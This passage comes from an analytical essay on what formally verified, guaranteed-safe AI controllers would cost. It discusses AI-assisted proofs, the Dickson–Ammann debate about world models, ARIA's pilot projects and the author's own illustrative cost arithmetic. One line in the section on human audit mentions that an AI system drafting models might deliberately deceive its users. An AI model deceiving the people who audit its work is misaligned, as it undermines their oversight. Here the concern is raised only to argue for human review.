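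xv6 is the best evidence that costs have collapsed. Two people with AI agents did without most of the simplifications that earlier teams relied on, and still needed only a few percent of the labour spent on seL4. They found ten bugs in the kernel, so the work was more than a demonstration on software that was already perfect. The agents also later translated the whole development from Rocq to Lean, with much less supervision than the original proof had required.

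Vero provides the best evidence for the opposite view. In one of its projects, a small smart contract (a program that holds money on a blockchain), every agent proved the same 17 of 23 specifications and failed on the other six. The 17 describe a single call, such as an attempt to deposit a negative amount, while the six cover every state the contract could reach after any sequence of calls. Proving those six requires an invariant, and no agent found a suitable one. Safety guarantees for AI systems, such as a guarantee that a grid's voltage will stay above a limit for the next hour, are usually of this second type.

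Vero's agents had only 90 minutes and no human help, so their failures don't show that AI can't produce such proofs. The xv6 proof is not easy and depends on many invariants of this kind, but experts worked closely with the agents on the design and often had to choose the abstractions themselves. The evidence is therefore most consistent with a large fall in the cost of proofs once somebody has found the right invariants. The cost of finding them without experts is still unknown, and could be tested by giving a similar kernel to competent engineers with no background in verification.

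It is also unknown whether the savings hold for larger systems. Nobody has yet reported using AI to prove the full functional correctness of a tightly connected system of 100,000 lines. xv6 is smaller than seL4, and Philipp's much larger collection consists of many separate modules with mostly modest guarantees. If effort still grows with the square of the specification's size, a 20-fold reduction in cost would allow a specification about 4.5 times as large for the same money (own arithmetic).

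## What models and specifications of physical systems cost

The savings measured in mathematics and software are mostly on proof. A certified grid controller also needs a world model, a safety specification and measurements of the real network, and critics and proponents disagree about how much AI can reduce the cost of these. Andrew Dickson made the pessimistic case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in August 2024. Nora Ammann replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

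### Would help come too late?

Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proofs. He argues that the hardest work comes before the proof, in writing the model and specification and measuring the state of the system, and he saw much less evidence that AI could help there. Human experts have already put millions of hours into problems such as modelling cells and mapping brains. He therefore doubts that artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that matches a human expert at any task, would change much soon, even if it were equivalent to adding several orders of magnitude more experts. On this view, major help would come only from superintelligent AI, and the dangers would have arrived by then too.

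The number of expert hours only weakly supports this conclusion. Five million hours is about 2,800 person-years, and a thousand AI agents that each matched a full-time expert would supply that much work in under three years (own arithmetic). Dickson's argument is stronger where progress depends on laboratories and instruments. He describes a map that Google researchers made of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map filled 1.4 petabytes, and people had checked only hundreds of its roughly 50,000 cells. AI agents could do much of the checking, but somebody would still have to scan the rest of the brain.

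Ammann agrees that the field must produce models and specifications much faster than it has. She thinks it can, because models don't have to be exact, AI can help people write them, and different AI systems can reuse them.

Ammann lists self-driving cars, along with passenger aviation and railways, among the current or near-future applications of guaranteed-safe AI, but gives no figures for the effort involved. Dickson points out that companies have invested heavily in these cars and still can't prove that one will not crash. Engineers can verify properties of the simplified models that a car uses on board, and Dickson expects such work to help save thousands of lives. A proof that a car will brake in time if its sensors are right would support Ammann's claim that the approach is useful, but it would not answer Dickson's objection, because the sensors may be wrong.

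### What a vague model saves, and what it costs

Ammann cites a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind as an example of how little detail a model may need. Its developers trained it in a simulation, and the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. They approximated the rubber with three extra springs. According to Ammann, this was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

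The robot shows that modellers can sometimes leave out fine physical detail without much loss. It is weaker evidence about guarantees because, as Ammann notes, the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot's developers could tolerate an unknown error because misjudging the rubber only loses a point, but a grid operator could not.

A conservative model avoids this problem by allowing for the worst case, but that makes the controller more cautious. Suppose a vaccine container is at 5°C and must stay below 8°C. If engineers know only that it warms by less than 0.6°C an hour, they can guarantee its safety for five hours. If they measure the container and establish a limit of 0.3°C an hour, they can guarantee ten. Suppose also that 300 shipments a year face delays of more than five hours, that 50 of these face more than ten, and that the controller must divert any shipment it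 cannot prove safe, at £2,000 each. Diversions then cost £600,000 a year with the vague model and £100,000 with the measured one, so the company would save money if measurement cost less than £500,000 a year (own arithmetic from invented figures). The cost formula has no term for this lost performance, so it understates the cost of a vague model.

The disagreement is sharpest in biology. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect someone would require simulating an entire body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations he found, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell with 2 billion atoms. Ammann replies that a safety guarantee could be much less ambitious and show only that the virus cannot enter a human cell. A computer would check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, modelling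 a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius each time. Assuming 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, this would take 90,000 checks. Ammann accepts that such a test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

Each check would still take a lot of computing. If the patch is 10 nanometres thick, its volume is about 314,000 cubic nanometres (own arithmetic). The quantum chemist quoted earlier gave a rate of days of computing per cubic nanometre, which would make an exact simulation impractical. Modellers would therefore need a far coarser approximation and a proof that it never misses a dangerous interaction.

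Zac Hatfield-Dodds is even more sceptical about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because scientists still can't explain much of the genetic material in the human body. The thousand years is rhetorical, but the gaps in knowledge matter because a conservative model is sound only if it covers every route to harm. For example, a test of cell entry would miss a route Dickson mentions, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

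Dalrymple and colleagues ask modellers to overapproximate the possible effects of an AI system "if feasible", and say that how much detail a model needs depends on the specification and the setting. A conservative model looks feasible for a power grid, but nobody has yet shown that one is feasible for a new virus.

### What ARIA's pilot teams have reported

ARIA's pilots for physical and operational systems could have provided measured modelling costs, but ARIA let the teams spend the money on sourcing datasets and designing ways to evaluate controllers. The table covers three of the nine teams.

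| Project | System to be modelled | People and time | Check against the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILS | Biopharmaceutical supply chains | More than 100 interviews in 2025 | Pilots planned for 2026 |
| SAGEflex | Batteries, heat pumps and electric vehicles on the grid | 15 months, two professors named | Benchmark problems planned |
| BPAI | Business processes | Four researchers named | Work with industry planned |

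The SAILS supply-chain project has published the most detail. HASH, the start-up that leads it, reports in *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* that the project's interviews covered more than 40 companies. HASH's staff built a library of supply-chain processes and worked with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams to turn these into mathematical models. HASH does not give the number of staff, the hours they spent or the size of the models.

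An equal share of the pilot money, about £600,000, would pay for roughly four person-years at the rate assumed earlier. The interviews probably took only a small part of this. At six hours of staff time each, including preparation and notes, 100 interviews would take a third of a person-year (own arithmetic). But HASH also develops software for defining and reviewing models under another part of the programme, so even its actual award might not show what the modelling cost.

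HASH found that access to usable data was the most consistent barrier. Some factory equipment stores its data only locally, and some applications need new sensors. Suppliers may be unwilling or contractually unable to share what they know. Companies also base production schedules on nominal processing and transport times that differ substantially from the real ones, so a model that used the numbers from a company's planning system would be inaccurate.

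Much of the knowledge is not in any system, because planners make important decisions from experience and rarely record their reasons. HASH's staff worked intensively with them to write it down. The team generated realistic synthetic data for prototypes but acknowledges that proper validation still requires the companies' own data. ARIA says the team "validated the most promising applications" of its approach. However, HASH's own report leaves tests of technical feasibility and operational safety to the 2026 pilots, so ARIA's description is not evidence that anyone has checked the models against a working supply chain.

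The two Oxford projects, SAGEflex and BPAI, give even less basis for an estimate. SAGEflex ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026, according to the University of Oxford. The university's announcement lists two professors and two research associates on BPAI, which uses PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models. If both associates worked full-time for the 12 to 15 months that ARIA allowed for pilots, they spent 2 to 2.5 person-years (own arithmetic) on the whole project, not only its models.

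Research related to SAGEflex suggests that the cost of a grid model lies less in its equations than in showing that it is right for a particular district. Morstyn, who leads SAGEflex, co-wrote *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), which describes a way to train a separate neural network for each device on the grid. During training, the software uses a model of the three-phase network, in which power flows through three sets of wires that may carry different loads, to calculate how each device's actions affect the grid. Once in use, each device relies only on its own local measurements. The equations of power flow are standard, so a team can reuse them with almost no extra work. To certify the controllers in a particular district, engineers would also have to show that the model's line data and demand ranges were right for that district, and then prove the required properties of the trained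 networks.

### A model and specification for one vaccine shipment

HASH's cold-chain example shows what the modelling work involves. Dei Vilkinsons, who co-leads SAILS, describes the method in a post for the software research lab Ink & Switch. He models supply chains with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token might be a batch of vaccine, and a place might be a supplier, vehicle, warehouse or quarantine area. In HASH's version, a stochastically and dynamically coloured Petri net, each token also carries quantities such as temperature and remaining shelf life, which change continuously and partly at random.

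Vilkinsons writes that this language can represent almost any cyber-physical system. Ink & Switch's *SDCPNs* (2026) applies it to an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. One set of tools can therefore serve many industries, which should reduce the one-off cost F, but this does not make any particular model accurate. A short model can also be hard to verify. Twenty batches that can each be in any of four places have about 1.1 trillion possible arrangements, before counting differences in temperature (own arithmetic).

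For a vaccine shipment, HASH's world model would include past and forecast conditions on each stage of the journey, alternative routes, the product's tolerance to heat and cold, and the availability of replacement stock. To fill it in, a company would need sensor readings, packaging tests, records of delays by route and season, weather data, and information on which customers need the product most urgently.

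The safety specification looks simple by comparison. The controller must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs assessment after a temperature breach, never choose an action that increases the risk of a breach, and never divert stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one. It must always detect breaches correctly.

The modellers couldn't turn even these rules into mathematics on their own. An action can increase risk only compared with some alternative, and waiting in a hot lorry may be no safer than taking a longer route. Someone has to rank the destinations. The requirement to detect every breach depends on the sensors, so it would have to become a claim about how often they fail. Rules for different applications may also conflict. In another of HASH's examples, a controller could respond to a shortage by shipping stock before a quality review was finished.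 Lawyers, regulators and pharmacists would have to decide when that was acceptable, and their time belongs in the specification cost s.

HASH cites an estimate that temperature breaches cost the pharmaceutical industry more than $35 billion a year. Companies could therefore afford a fairly expensive model if it prevented even a small share of these losses, but HASH has not published a cost for the model.

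### AI assistants and human audit

Ammann wants AI to assist human modellers by drafting parts of a model, suggesting changes and looking for counterexamples, such as a situation that the model allows but an expert would find surprising. She does not want to automate the work fully, because an AI system might make mistakes or deliberately deceive its users. People would have to be able to audit the finished model, as in the Open Agency Architecture.

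She cites WorldCoder as early evidence that this is possible. WorldCoder is an AI agent that writes a program to describe its environment and revises the program as it learns more. Its developers tested it in simple simulated worlds, including the puzzle game Sokoban, where the rules are exact and an agent can try any move without harming anyone. People modelling a real grid don't have exact rules to work from, and they could harm someone by experimenting.

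Supply chains have a longer history of automatic modelling. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* describes process mining, in which software derives a model such as a Petri net from recorded data. The software can recover a batch's usual route through a factory and the time spent at each stage, but it cannot recover a planner's unrecorded reasons for sending one batch a different way or describe a disruption that has never happened. HASH tried to fill these gaps with interviews.

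Neither Ammann's reply nor her 2026 thesis reports how accurate AI-written models of physical systems are, or how long people take to correct them. The closest measurement is the xv6 team's comparison of its model of a computer with real and simulated machines, but a grid company cannot test its model by disconnecting substations thousands of times.

Requiring human audit also limits how much AI can reduce costs. Suppose one expert needs 10 hours to write a component of a model and a second needs 3 hours to check it. If AI writes the component at negligible cost, the work still takes 3 of the original 13 hours, so its cost falls by a factor of at most 4.3. If one component in five needs another 6 hours of correction, the average rises to 4.2 hours and the factor drops to 3.1. At that rate, 200 components in a 1,000-component model would start with a fault, and reviewers who missed one fault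 in ten would leave 20 in the finished model (own arithmetic from invented figures).

Better tools could shorten the audit, and ARIA is paying for some. In her thesis, Ammann writes that as proof becomes automatic, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions people must review. She wants software that shows reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions that most need their attention. She leaves open how much AI can help, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

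In fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, she suggests that verification might have to establish only that a model is consistent, not that it is correct. Checking consistency would be useful to scientists and much easier to automate, but a consistent model can still be false, so consistency alone could not support a guarantee about the real world.

### How far models can be reused

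HASH's examples support Ammann's claim about reuse, at least within a single company. HASH's models for temperature control, production and disruption response all need transport times, and most of its applications need information about products, suppliers and demand. A company that has cleaned and connected these records for one application could build the next one more cheaply.

Reuse between companies is harder. A competitor could use the same Petri net for a warehouse but would need its own processing times, failure rates and contracts. Rules also differ between countries, which can prevent pharmaceutical companies from moving chemically identical products between markets. A shared library would therefore save more on a model's structure than on its data and local rules.

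### How much cheaper the whole job could become

Suppose that AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times cheaper and leaves everything else unchanged. The total effort then falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

For seL4, the 12 person-years of verification and 2.2 of design and coding add up to 14.2, so *a* is about 0.85. If AI made verification 50 times cheaper, the total would fall to 2.44 person-years, a factor of about 5.8. This is an upper bound for a 50-fold saving on proof alone, because the 12 person-years include some work on specifications. If people still spent 7 person-months writing those, the factor would be about 4.7. If AI also made design and coding five times cheaper, it would rise to about 11. (All the calculations in this part are own arithmetic.)

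Proof is likely to be a smaller share of the work in a physical application. If it were 40%, a purely illustrative figure, cutting its cost by a factor of 50 would cut the total cost by a factor of only 1.6. The next table shows how the total reduction varies with this share.

| Proof as a share of all work | Proof 10 times cheaper | Proof 50 times cheaper | Proof free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
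| 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 85%, as for seL4 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |

If proof accounts for 40% of the total cost, the first tenfold reduction in its cost achieves nearly all of the saving possible from cheaper proof. Reducing the total much further would require making the other work cheaper. Suppose the remaining 60% is 35% for the model, 15% for the controller and 10% for the specification (these shares are also invented). The savings then add up as follows.

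| What AI makes cheaper | Reduction in total effort |
|---|---|
| Proof, 50 times | 1.6 |
| Also the controller, 5 times | 2.0 |
| Also the model, 3 times | 3.9 |
| Also the specification, 3 times | 5.3 |

The threefold saving on the model is close to the one in the audit example. It raises the total saving from a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, while further improvement in proof would hardly change the total. Reusing models could have a similar effect. If a second application took 70% of its model from the first and AI did not speed up the rest of the modelling, the total saving would be a factor of 4.1.

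These calculations support part of Dickson's argument, because if proof is less than half of the work, making only proof cheap would leave most of the cost in place. They also show that even a threefold saving under human audit would make a large difference, so Ammann's case doesn't require AI to write perfect models without help. It depends on whether experts can review an AI-written model much faster than they could write one, which a pilot team could measure by recording the hours for both.

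Dickson's objection is also about dates, and saving labour may not shorten a project by as much. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann leaves open how quickly the methods will spread from cybersecurity to physical systems. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. If a grid project takes 24 months and engineers need 12 of them to record demand through every season, the project would still take a year even if AI did everything else instantly. A company with several years of good records could skip that wait, but in a district where thousands of households have just installed heat pumps and batteries, records from past winters may not show what demand will be like next winter.
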